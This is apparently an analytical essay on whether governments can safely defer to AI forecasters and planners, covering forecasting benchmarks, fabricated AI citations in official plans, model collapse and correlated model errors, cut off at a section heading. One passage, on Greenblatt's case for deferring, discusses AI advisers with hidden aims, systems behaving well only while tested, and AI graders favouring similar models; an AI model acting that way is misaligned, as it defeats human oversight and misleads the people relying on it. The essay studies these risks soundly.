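A doctor may read a chest scan alongside a system that detects tumours more accurately than she does. If neither has any information beyond the scan, preemption serves the patient well, and a doctor who trusts her own reading over the system's will miss tumours. But if the patient has mentioned an old operation that left a scar, strict preemption would have her ignore it, while Lange's last condition gives her a reason to pause before deferring. She may not need to overrule the system, because she can often add the operation to the record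 and run the system again. A biopsy will soon show whether she or the system was right. After a few thousand such cases, the hospital can work out how often doctors are right when they overrule the system.

The thirty-year food and water plan fails Lange's first condition because the system has proved itself on harvests but not on groundwater. Preemption gives the ministry no reason to defer either, because it applies only to an authority that is more reliable on the subject in question. But the ministry still needs a plan, and its own hydrologists have no thirty-year record, so if it rejects the system's advice it has to follow someone whose accuracy is just as uncertain. The useful comparison is between the system and the next-best adviser, but there is very little evidence for comparing them on long-term plans.

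### Why a long-term plan is hard to check

A planner has to forecast what will happen, find a strategy that makes many decisions fit together, and choose the goals the strategy should serve. An adviser can be excellent at forecasting but poor at strategy. Even an adviser who is good at both has no special claim to choose a country's goals.

Even forecasts are hard to check when they look decades ahead. A ministry can score a hundred three-month forecasts within three months, but it can't score a forecast about 2056 until 2056, long after the supplier has replaced the AI system that made it. Human forecasters' long-range predictions are just as hard to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows up 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 near-term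 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, subject experts did about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events.

Planners can learn little about a forecaster from one long-range forecast, even after its date has passed. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system built by FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7 per cent and gave sensible reasons: there are more than 200 viruses, fifty years of vaccine attempts have failed, and people are reluctant to use a nasal spray every day for a mild illness. Even if colds do halve, 7 per cent may have been a fair estimate. Planners would need a large set of such forecasts to check whether events that the system rates at 7 per cent happen about 7 per cent of the time.

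A plan also changes the world it predicts. If the ministry announces that the wells will run low in fifteen years, farmers who believe it may save water, which would make the forecast wrong. Or they may pump as much as they can while the water lasts, and the wells will run low sooner.

Finally, the ministry sees only the results of the plan it adopts. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* explores this problem in a mathematical model of an industry where every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent picks from a huge catalogue, observes only how its choice performs, and updates its beliefs. In time, the agents' predictions become almost perfect, and each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs. But an agent may have misjudged an option at the start and never tried it, so a better strategy can stay undiscovered permanently. Human managers can break this pattern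 by adding a new option to the catalogue, but they have no incentive to do so when profits are high enough.

The model leaves out a lot, and human organisations make the same mistake. But it gives planners less reason to assume that a system with accurate forecasts is giving the best advice. A ministry that subsidises wheat on the system's advice might see accurate wheat forecasts for decades and never learn that another crop would have used half the water.

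### How well AI systems forecast now

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities that people and AI systems give to yes-or-no questions. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI points out that models cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

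The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead of the best models, about a year's progress for the models, and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. The institute uses a version of the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty because the newest models and the superforecasters have answered different questions.

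AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a little earlier than superforecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events. On questions generated from data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in provisional results. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February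 thought AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters stopped taking part two years ago while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has a stake in the result, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

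Market questions have another weakness, because an entrant can do well by copying the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they were given with each question. As of 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore show mainly that both stay close to a good market price. Planners would have no such price for a question like how fast one aquifer in a small country refills.

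Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a test in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. When it launched the current version of the test in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 AI entrants and 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their records, answered 99 of the questions. The AI entrants could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten AI entrants that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer.

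For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the AI team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{probability given by the AI team}}{\text{probability given by the professionals}}\right).$$

The AI team averaged −1.25 points per question, about what it would score if the professionals gave an 80 per cent chance to an event that happened and the AI team gave 79 per cent. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had averaged −20, which corresponds to 80 per cent against 65. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI entrant.

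In a more open contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, hundreds of entrants answered questions that would resolve by September. AI systems took first, second and fifth places, the first time an AI had won, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved regards such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. He attributes the systems' success to speed, since they can do a week of his research in half an hour, but finds that they are sometimes too confident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

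On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters and cost far less. A ministry that refused to use them to forecast next season's harvest would be relying on AI too little. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government.

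### From months to decades

Skilled forecasters can predict further ahead than ordinary ones, but the research covers short periods. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Thirty years is more than 36 times as long as 300 days.

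Nobody has yet shown how AI accuracy holds up over such a period. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, cites one encouraging study of twenty-five-year forecasts by human forecasters. An ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent history from a model and ask it to forecast that history. Even a model that forecast the twentieth century well might do badly on the twenty-first.

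The ministry also needs conditional forecasts of how much water farmers will have if it builds the dam and if it does not. About a year before the post appeared, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the best human forecasters.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose governments tend to build dams during droughts, and droughts tend to last. A forecaster could then correctly predict poor harvests after dam-building, even though the dams didn't cause them. A planner needs a causal forecast of what the dam itself would change. The institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which they can't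 do with a real country.

A plan for 2056 also depends on technology, and according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI every year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that changes this fast. Some experts instead count the yearly misses as one large miss, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. In either case, errors about AI can affect forecasts on other subjects. FutureSearch's answer about colds, for example, assumed that AI would not transform medical research before 2040.

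### Giving an AI strategist authority

Even with accurate forecasts, the ministry would still have to make its decisions fit together. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models this problem for a firm. Gans follows the economist Eric Van den Steen in treating a strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, a firm gains from getting each decision right on its own terms and also from making decisions that match. A strategist, human or AI, either controls a decision or recommends a choice to the manager who makes it.

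Let *s* be the chance that the strategist is right, *m* the chance that the manager is right, and *ρ* (rho) the chance that the manager follows the recommendation. A strategist with control gets the decision right with probability *s*. One who can only advise gets it right with probability *ρs* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*. Control therefore adds

$$(1-\rho)(s-m).$$

Gans illustrates the model with invented figures for two decisions:

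| | AI right | Manager right | Manager follows the AI | Result with advice | Result with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising a supply chain | 90% | 80% | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Entering a new market | 70% | 60% | 40% | 64% | 70% |

The last two columns follow from the formula above. Gans's expression for the value of control gives larger differences because it treats accepted advice as no better than the manager's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the model's definition of accuracy. Both versions support his main conclusion that giving an AI strategist authority matters least where plentiful data make its advantage easy to see, because managers will follow its advice anyway.

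The strategist can also add value without knowing more than the managers about any one decision. If the dams, pumping limits and crop subsidies have to suit one another, one coherent plan may work better than three better-informed plans that conflict. This is a reason to follow an AI system even if its individual forecasts are no better than the ministry's.

Gans mostly treats disagreement as an obstacle to following good advice. For the ministry with the 90 per cent system, though, disagreement marks the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Giving the system control because officials distrust it would remove that warning. In another abstract of the paper, Gans adds that a transparent AI can guide people by persuasion, but an opaque one needs formal control for its expertise to be useful. For a thirty-year plan, that would mean giving a system more authority when officials were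 less able to follow its reasoning.

In *AI as strategist*, a 2026 article for managers, Gans assumes that AI is better with data and people are better at judgement, though he admits that this extrapolates from stereotypes. He suggests a cautious division of labour in which an energy utility could let AI balance the grid while people decide on long-term investment in renewables. The AI might then take a larger part in planning capacity as it proved reliable in daily operations. Expanding its role on that basis repeats the ministry's mistake of trusting a system on groundwater because it was good at harvests.

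### Choosing the goals

Planners face moral questions that forecasts cannot settle, such as whose valley to flood, or how much grain people should go without today so that others can eat in 2056. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes and rejects an argument for deferring to AI even on these questions. According to that argument, people care more about one victim they can picture than about thousands they cannot, neglect the future, and fail to cooperate on shared problems. A system without these failings might therefore treat people who are not yet born more fairly than any elected government does.

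The institute replies that making choices and learning from mistakes is part of a good human life, so people lose something even when an AI gives them the right answer. This is more convincing for a person choosing a career than for a farmer whose pumping quota someone else would set anyway. A better objection for public planning is that if people have almost no idea what the best future looks like, they cannot be confident that they have told the system to maximise the right thing. Their later satisfaction would not prove that it chose well, because the system may have changed what they want.

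The accuracy argument also doesn't apply to questions such as whose valley should be flooded. It depends on a record of right and wrong answers, and nobody can score an adviser's answers to such questions. An AI system can still help by showing who would gain and lose under each plan, or by pointing out that a minister's stated aims conflict.

### Greenblatt's case for deferring anyway

Planners may not always be able to avoid deferring to AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that avoiding deference will become uncompetitive, and eventually infeasible, for more and more decisions as AI systems improve. His subject is how to manage the dangers of advanced AI itself. He discusses full deference, in which AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handle outside threats and make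 the strategic decisions. He thinks this is probably the best option if people are badly short of time, though he does not argue for that in the post.

AI advisers that planners defer to would have to be free of hidden aims. They would need to pursue people's interests faithfully on huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and show good judgement where feedback is poor or missing. Greenblatt suggests the judgement of the best human experts as a rough target. He would defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, since people can oversee weaker systems more easily. People could also defer only partly for a time, and keep making the strategic choices until they had a system that could make them well.

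Greenblatt proposes to test the advisers' behaviour and improve them until they do well, but people can only mark tests whose answers they can judge. The testers would have to show that good conduct on those tests carries over to work that nobody can check. Forecasters face the same problem, since accuracy on questions about the next quarter may not carry over to questions about 2056. Greenblatt acknowledges the gap between work people can check and work they can't, and in his post he sets aside the possibility that a system deliberately behaves well only while people are testing it.

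The first advisers need not be perfect if they can improve the next ones. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Inside the basin, trust becomes safer over time because flaws shrink. For example, if each generation of advisers passes on 80 per cent of its flaws, about a tenth remain after ten generations. Outside the basin, flaws grow and trust becomes riskier. If each generation makes the flaws 20 per cent worse, they are about six times as large after ten generations.

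Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, but he acknowledges that little supports this estimate. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it would be to enter. Nobody knows how wise the first advisers would have to be. Keeping each generation trustworthy might take more work than making it more capable, and the advisers might be unable to tell when they had done enough. For example, an adviser that wrongly thinks an aquifer refills quickly could well rate a successor lower for disagreeing.

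He regards haste as a great danger and would much prefer more time. But his test for deferring to AI is whether it looks better than the alternatives, and he notes that as time runs out, deferring could pass this test while still being extremely risky. A ministry in its third year of drought might reason the same way and adopt a plan it would have rejected a year earlier.

Mistakes about values could be harder to correct than mistakes about water. Each generation of advisers might pass them on to the next, and people who had grown up with the results might see nothing wrong. The public could also lose the skill to make decisions while keeping the legal right to take them back. Greenblatt proposes that people keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth. He says the advisers should keep options open and stay "corrigible", meaning open to correction by some group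 of people or an institution that people run. He does not specify which group that should be.

When planners hand urgent decisions to an AI system to avoid delay, those decisions limit the choices left for people to consider over several years. For example, a ministry could let the system manage a drought but have the cabinet decide how much groundwater to leave for 2056. By the time the cabinet met, the system might have placed the dams and settled which farms survived. Ministers would then choose among the system's options, using its cost estimates. If it had overestimated the cost of saving water, the cabinet would probably leave too little.

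## How one AI error can spread into many decisions

Suppose the AI system behind the thirty-year plan overestimates how fast the main aquifer refills. The error does harm once an official accepts the estimate, the plan records it, and later planners or AI models treat the plan as evidence. Error propagation is the spread of one mistake into the documents, decisions and models that build on it.

People can catch an AI error before they accept the AI's answer, before they record it, or before they reuse the record. If they caught half the errors at each point, one in eight would get past all three checks, and if they caught only a fifth, about half would. The later checks may well be weaker, because a ministry official who accepts a figure tends to record it under the ministry's name and leave out the doubts that came with it.

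A language model produces true and false figures the same way, by predicting likely text, so readers usually can't tell from the wording whether a figure is true. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that plausible errors can be more dangerous than glaring ones, because organisations rarely adopt a system that looks broken.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

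*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a paper from the Wharton School, reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, that tested how readily people accept wrong answers. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Someone who surrenders in this sense has stopped following the argument, unlike someone who uses a calculator for one step of it.

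Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. One well-known question asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people think of 10. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

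In the first experiment, 238 people had access to ChatGPT and 121 did not. Those with access used it on a little over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 93 per cent of the time if it was right. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 per cent against 65), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

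The third experiment tested a possible remedy. Some of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly, including those on which they had access to ChatGPT but did not use it.

| | Working alone | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
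| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The 80 per cent figure overstates how many mistakes ChatGPT caused. ChatGPT's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and people may have asked for help mainly with questions they couldn't answer. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage, and amounts to one extra mistake for every seven questions ChatGPT got wrong.

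The same figures also support using the system. If people in the first experiment kept consulting it in the same way, they would do better with it than alone as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. But a thousand people who accept the same wrong answer all make the same mistake, instead of the different ones they would make working alone.

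Reward and feedback made people more selective. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, and accepted right advice slightly more often. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they still did almost 19 points worse than if they had worked alone. In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Those who consulted ChatGPT at least twice under this limit answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. A ministry setting emergency pumping limits during a drought would face similar time pressure.

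People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to. These results come from short puzzles in a single session, with an assistant far less reliable than current ones. Officials who know their subject and have a week to think might do much better.

The third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the conversations meant to establish its track record, a language model argued for the right answer all, half or none of the time.

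When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the models' records had no reliable effect on whether people followed them. Five minutes of open conversation therefore did little to help people recognise an adviser that was always wrong. Officials working on a thirty-year plan mostly lack such feedback too.

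### Calibration debt

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. In their account, repeated good experience increases reliance faster than the evidence warrants, because speed and convenience take the place of checking. Serious failures may be too rare to bring reliance back down, so people may first notice the gap in a case with serious consequences.

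Rare errors are hard to learn about from experience. If a system gets one answer in 200 badly wrong, an official who asks it 100 questions has a 61 per cent chance of never meeting such an error. Even an official who checks all 100 answers and finds them correct can't rule out an error rate of 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty. At that rate, a plan containing 500 figures would have about 15 bad ones. Few officials will check all 100 answers, so they will count some errors as correct answers.

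Calibration debt is a hypothesis, which Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate with a schematic curve rather than measured data. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance instead tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If that is typical, organisations may over-rely on a system from the day they install it.

When Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers, people followed the models more often (83 per cent against 65), and a good record helped the models more than the humans. Five conversations are too few to show how ten years of accurate harvest forecasts would affect a ministry's caution about groundwater.

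### False output in official plans

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a ten-year education plan, the Education Accord, in August 2025. The provincial government's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) presented it as a vision with 110 "calls to transformation", informed by wide consultation. Two education professors led the work for 18 months, and the province spent more than C\$755,000 on it.

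Within weeks, the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the plan's citations referred to documents that did not exist. Academics at the province's Memorial University had searched for the sources and not found them. Jacobs notes in *Education report promoting AI ethics under fire for fake sources* that the plan recommended teaching students and educators the ethics of AI.

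The people responsible disagreed about the cause. The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal* reports that the education minister at the time denied any use of AI and said the errors had not affected the recommendations. The professors thought the errors were introduced after they gave the report to the government. After a new government took office, its education department described the false references as "generated by AI", hired an outside firm to check every citation, and promised a corrected version in the new year, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*.

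After the discovery, officials took the plan offline, and the new premier said his government would review it one recommendation at a time. It is less clear whether the false citations had altered any recommendation. James LeBlanc, a physicist who read the report, gave one reason to doubt the minister's assurance. He said some of the report's key statements relied on a single reference, which was fake.

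The province's health workforce plan had a similar problem, but its false citations were more closely tied to spending decisions. Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote the 526-page plan for almost C\$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reports at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. The plan used one to support the claim that paying staff to stay costs less in the long run than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, who was listed as a co-author of that paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one.

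The claim about retention payments may still be true, but a health department that relied on it would have spent money based on evidence nobody had collected. Deloitte did not respond to the outlet's questions, and nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote those citations. In late November 2025 the plan was still on the government's website, with no disclosure of AI use.

In March 2026, South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* reports that the policy would have created an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, and given companies tax breaks. The South African news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

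The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. In this case the error clearly changed a decision, and it delayed the government's policy by most of a year. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reports a promise of a new draft by March.

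Reporters and academics outside government found these errors after officials had approved the documents. We can't tell from these cases how common such errors are. A fabricated citation is about the easiest AI error to catch, because anyone with a library catalogue can look for the source. If a plan cited a real hydrology paper for a refill rate that the paper did not support, a reader would have to find the paper, understand it and notice the mismatch. Such mismatches are probably under-reported.

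### When the record becomes evidence

One of the false sources in the Education Accord, a plan for a province's schools, was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. The National Film Board of Canada confirmed that it had never made such a film. Jacobs reports that the identical entry appears in a University of Victoria style guide, as an invented example of how to format a citation. A person could have copied it as easily as an AI system.

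Readers who don't know the reasons behind a claim have to judge its source instead, which Hila regards as their duty. Citations are supposed to let them do this. But when an official plan cites a paper that doesn't exist, the next author can cite the plan, which is a real document. After a few rounds of this, a search may return five government documents that give the same figure for the aquifer. If four of them copied it from the first, the five together provide no more evidence than the first alone.

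AI systems that search for documents before answering can spread an error faster. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "legitimacy laundering", in which retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not support. They also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which a weakly supported output becomes a polished document that omits the original doubts. For example, the ministry's system might estimate the aquifer's yearly refill at 50 million cubic metres, with a plausible range from 35 to 65, and the plan might print only the 50 million. When another official asks about the aquifer two years later, the system retrieves the plan and reports 50 million as the government's figure.

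### Training new models on old models' output

Developers also train new models on text that earlier models wrote, often without being able to tell which text that is. Doing this repeatedly can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

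Rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular aquifer, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents that resemble the previous model's training text. The chance that none of them mentions the aquifer is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Once one model's training text omits the aquifer, later models have no source from which to learn about it. Common facts last much longer, so the models can still sound competent while losing the local details a planner needs.

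In Shumailov's experiment, each generation's output replaced most or all of the original text. Keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that new text on the internet normally adds to old text instead of replacing it. They trained series of models both ways. Quality fell when synthetic data replaced the original data, but the models avoided collapse when they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it.

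They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model. Let *E* be the first generation's error. If each data set replaces the one before, the error after *n* generations is *nE*. If the data sets accumulate, the error is at most

$$E\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E.$$

After ten generations, replacing the data each time makes the error ten times as large. Accumulating data keeps the error below twice its original size, however many generations there are, because each new data set is a smaller share of the whole and its noise adds less to the error.

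Much of the later dispute is about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), showed in another mathematical setting that even 1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, though this does not make the model useless. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), counted eight definitions of collapse in the research and argued that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid. In July 2026, Kasneci and Kasneci still treated collapse as a risk, but said its severity and timing depend on access to fresh human data and on how developers choose their training text.

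On balance, the evidence suggests that developers can prevent the severe form if they keep good human data. But this offers the ministry limited reassurance, because the proofs and experiments measure a model's average quality, and a model can be excellent on average and still get one refill rate wrong. Keeping all the old data preserves the original aquifer survey along with the twenty later documents that repeat the wrong figure. Developers also depend on people continuing to produce new data.

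### Why asking several AI systems may not help

A cautious ministry might ask twenty AI systems the same question and average their answers. Averaging helps less when the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each system's estimate is right on average but typically misses by σ (sigma), and the correlation between any two systems' errors is ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that knowing one system's error doesn't help predict another's, while a ρ of 1 means that all the systems make exactly the same error.

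The variance of the average is the sum of *n* separate variances and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, divided by *n*²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Only the shared part of the variance, ρσ², stays the same as *n* grows; the part specific to each system shrinks. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, for σ = 10. This could mean 10 million cubic metres of water a year.

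| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Twenty systems with a correlation of 0.5 are worth slightly less than two independent ones. The ministry would do better with five systems at a correlation of 0.2 than with a hundred at 0.5. It might also mistake near-unanimous answers from the twenty systems for strong evidence if it assumes the systems are independent.

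A less accurate adviser can be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors are closer to those of the system already in use. If the ministry adds a second AI system whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the typical error falls from 10 to 8.7. If it instead consults a hydrologist whose estimates typically miss by 15 but whose errors are unrelated to the first system's, and gives her estimate 30 per cent of the weight and the system's 70 per cent, the typical error falls to 8.3. She must make her estimate before seeing the system's.

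*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often more than 350 AI models made the same mistakes. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared errors more often, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

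The 60 per cent figure is a rate of agreement, so it can't simply replace ρ in the formula. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty tests, since two good models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer if the answer key is wrong. The trend with capability is more worrying than either number because it suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Goel and colleagues also found that models grading other models' work favoured those similar to themselves, which makes a second AI system a weaker reviewer than it appears.

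Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, can do harm even if nothing goes badly wrong. Imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm to choose gets whoever that ranking put next. If the second firm has its own ranking, it independently assesses everyone left and may notice someone the first ranking undervalued. Both firms can prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate than their own judgement, yet together they can make worse hires than if each had relied on its own.

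This result depends on the firms competing for the same candidates, so it does not apply to every shared adviser. Two villages checking whether their wells are safe lose nothing by using the same accurate test. The result applies better to a country whose regions could try different crops but all follow one recommendation, so nobody tries the others.

### When one central source is easier to correct

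Shared errors also have the advantage that one correction can reach everybody. If ten water districts rely on ten consultants, a mistake in one consultant's method may survive for years after the others have fixed theirs. If all ten rely on one AI system, an engineer can replace a faulty survey in its document collection once. An official in any of the districts could notice the problem first, and the other nine would benefit.

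Suppose ten districts each rely on an independent consultant who has a 20 per cent chance of overestimating groundwater, and each error lasts five years before someone finds it. On average, the country will suffer ten "district-years" of bad policy (10 districts × 0.2 × 5 years). Now suppose all ten districts rely on one central system with a 10 per cent chance of making the error. The average is five district-years if people find the error in five years, which is better than with the consultants, but fifteen if they take fifteen years, which is worse. In general, the central source does less damage on average when its chance of error multiplied by the time to correct it is smaller than the same product for the independent sources.

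Averages don't show how the damage is distributed. The chance that all ten districts go wrong together is 10 per cent with the central system and about one in ten million with independent consultants. If nine districts can send water to the tenth, the country can cope with scattered errors much more easily than with one shared error of the same total size. Independent consultants also disagree with one another, which gives people a reason to look for a mistake. Without that disagreement, the central system's errors may take longer to correct.

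AI can shorten that time by finding errors that people have missed. A 2024 study of black plastic kitchen utensils made exposure to a toxic flame retardant look close to the safe limit because it miscalculated 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. Peer reviewers missed the error, and a human reader later caught it. *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (*Nature*, 2025) reports that researchers then showed a language model could find it in seconds. Such tools also raise false alarms, so someone still has to check what they flag. But a program that looked up every reference in the Education Accord would probably have caught the false ones before publication.

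Central correction works best when people find the error quickly, the correction reaches every copy, and people can still reverse decisions based on the error. South Africa's draft policy met these conditions fairly well. Reporters found the false sources within about two weeks, and the government withdrew the whole document with one official notice before any of it had taken effect. A wrong tax table in a widely used AI system would also suit central correction, since taxpayers would soon complain and the government could refund them.

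The error in the aquifer figure would be much harder to correct. By the time the wells ran noticeably low, the wrong number would have been used in decisions about crop subsidies and bank loans, and it would be in the training text of later models. Even after correcting the system's own copy, the ministry would have to find every document that had used the old figure, and it would be too late to move the dams.

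## How reliance on AI can reduce the knowledge people produce

An AI system that made no errors could still leave a society knowing less, because people who get good advice may stop finding things out themselves. A farmer in a dry region might measure the water level in his well every month to decide when to pump. His figures also help his neighbours and government hydrologists understand the aquifer. If an AI system tells him when to pump, he has little reason to keep measuring, and everyone else loses his figures.

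Knowledge collapse is a lasting fall in shared human knowledge that occurs because people have less reason to learn or to consult varied sources. It differs from model collapse, which is a decline in the AI models themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, worked out mathematically how knowledge collapse could happen. The working paper is purely theoretical and was released in February without peer review.

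### Learning for oneself and for others

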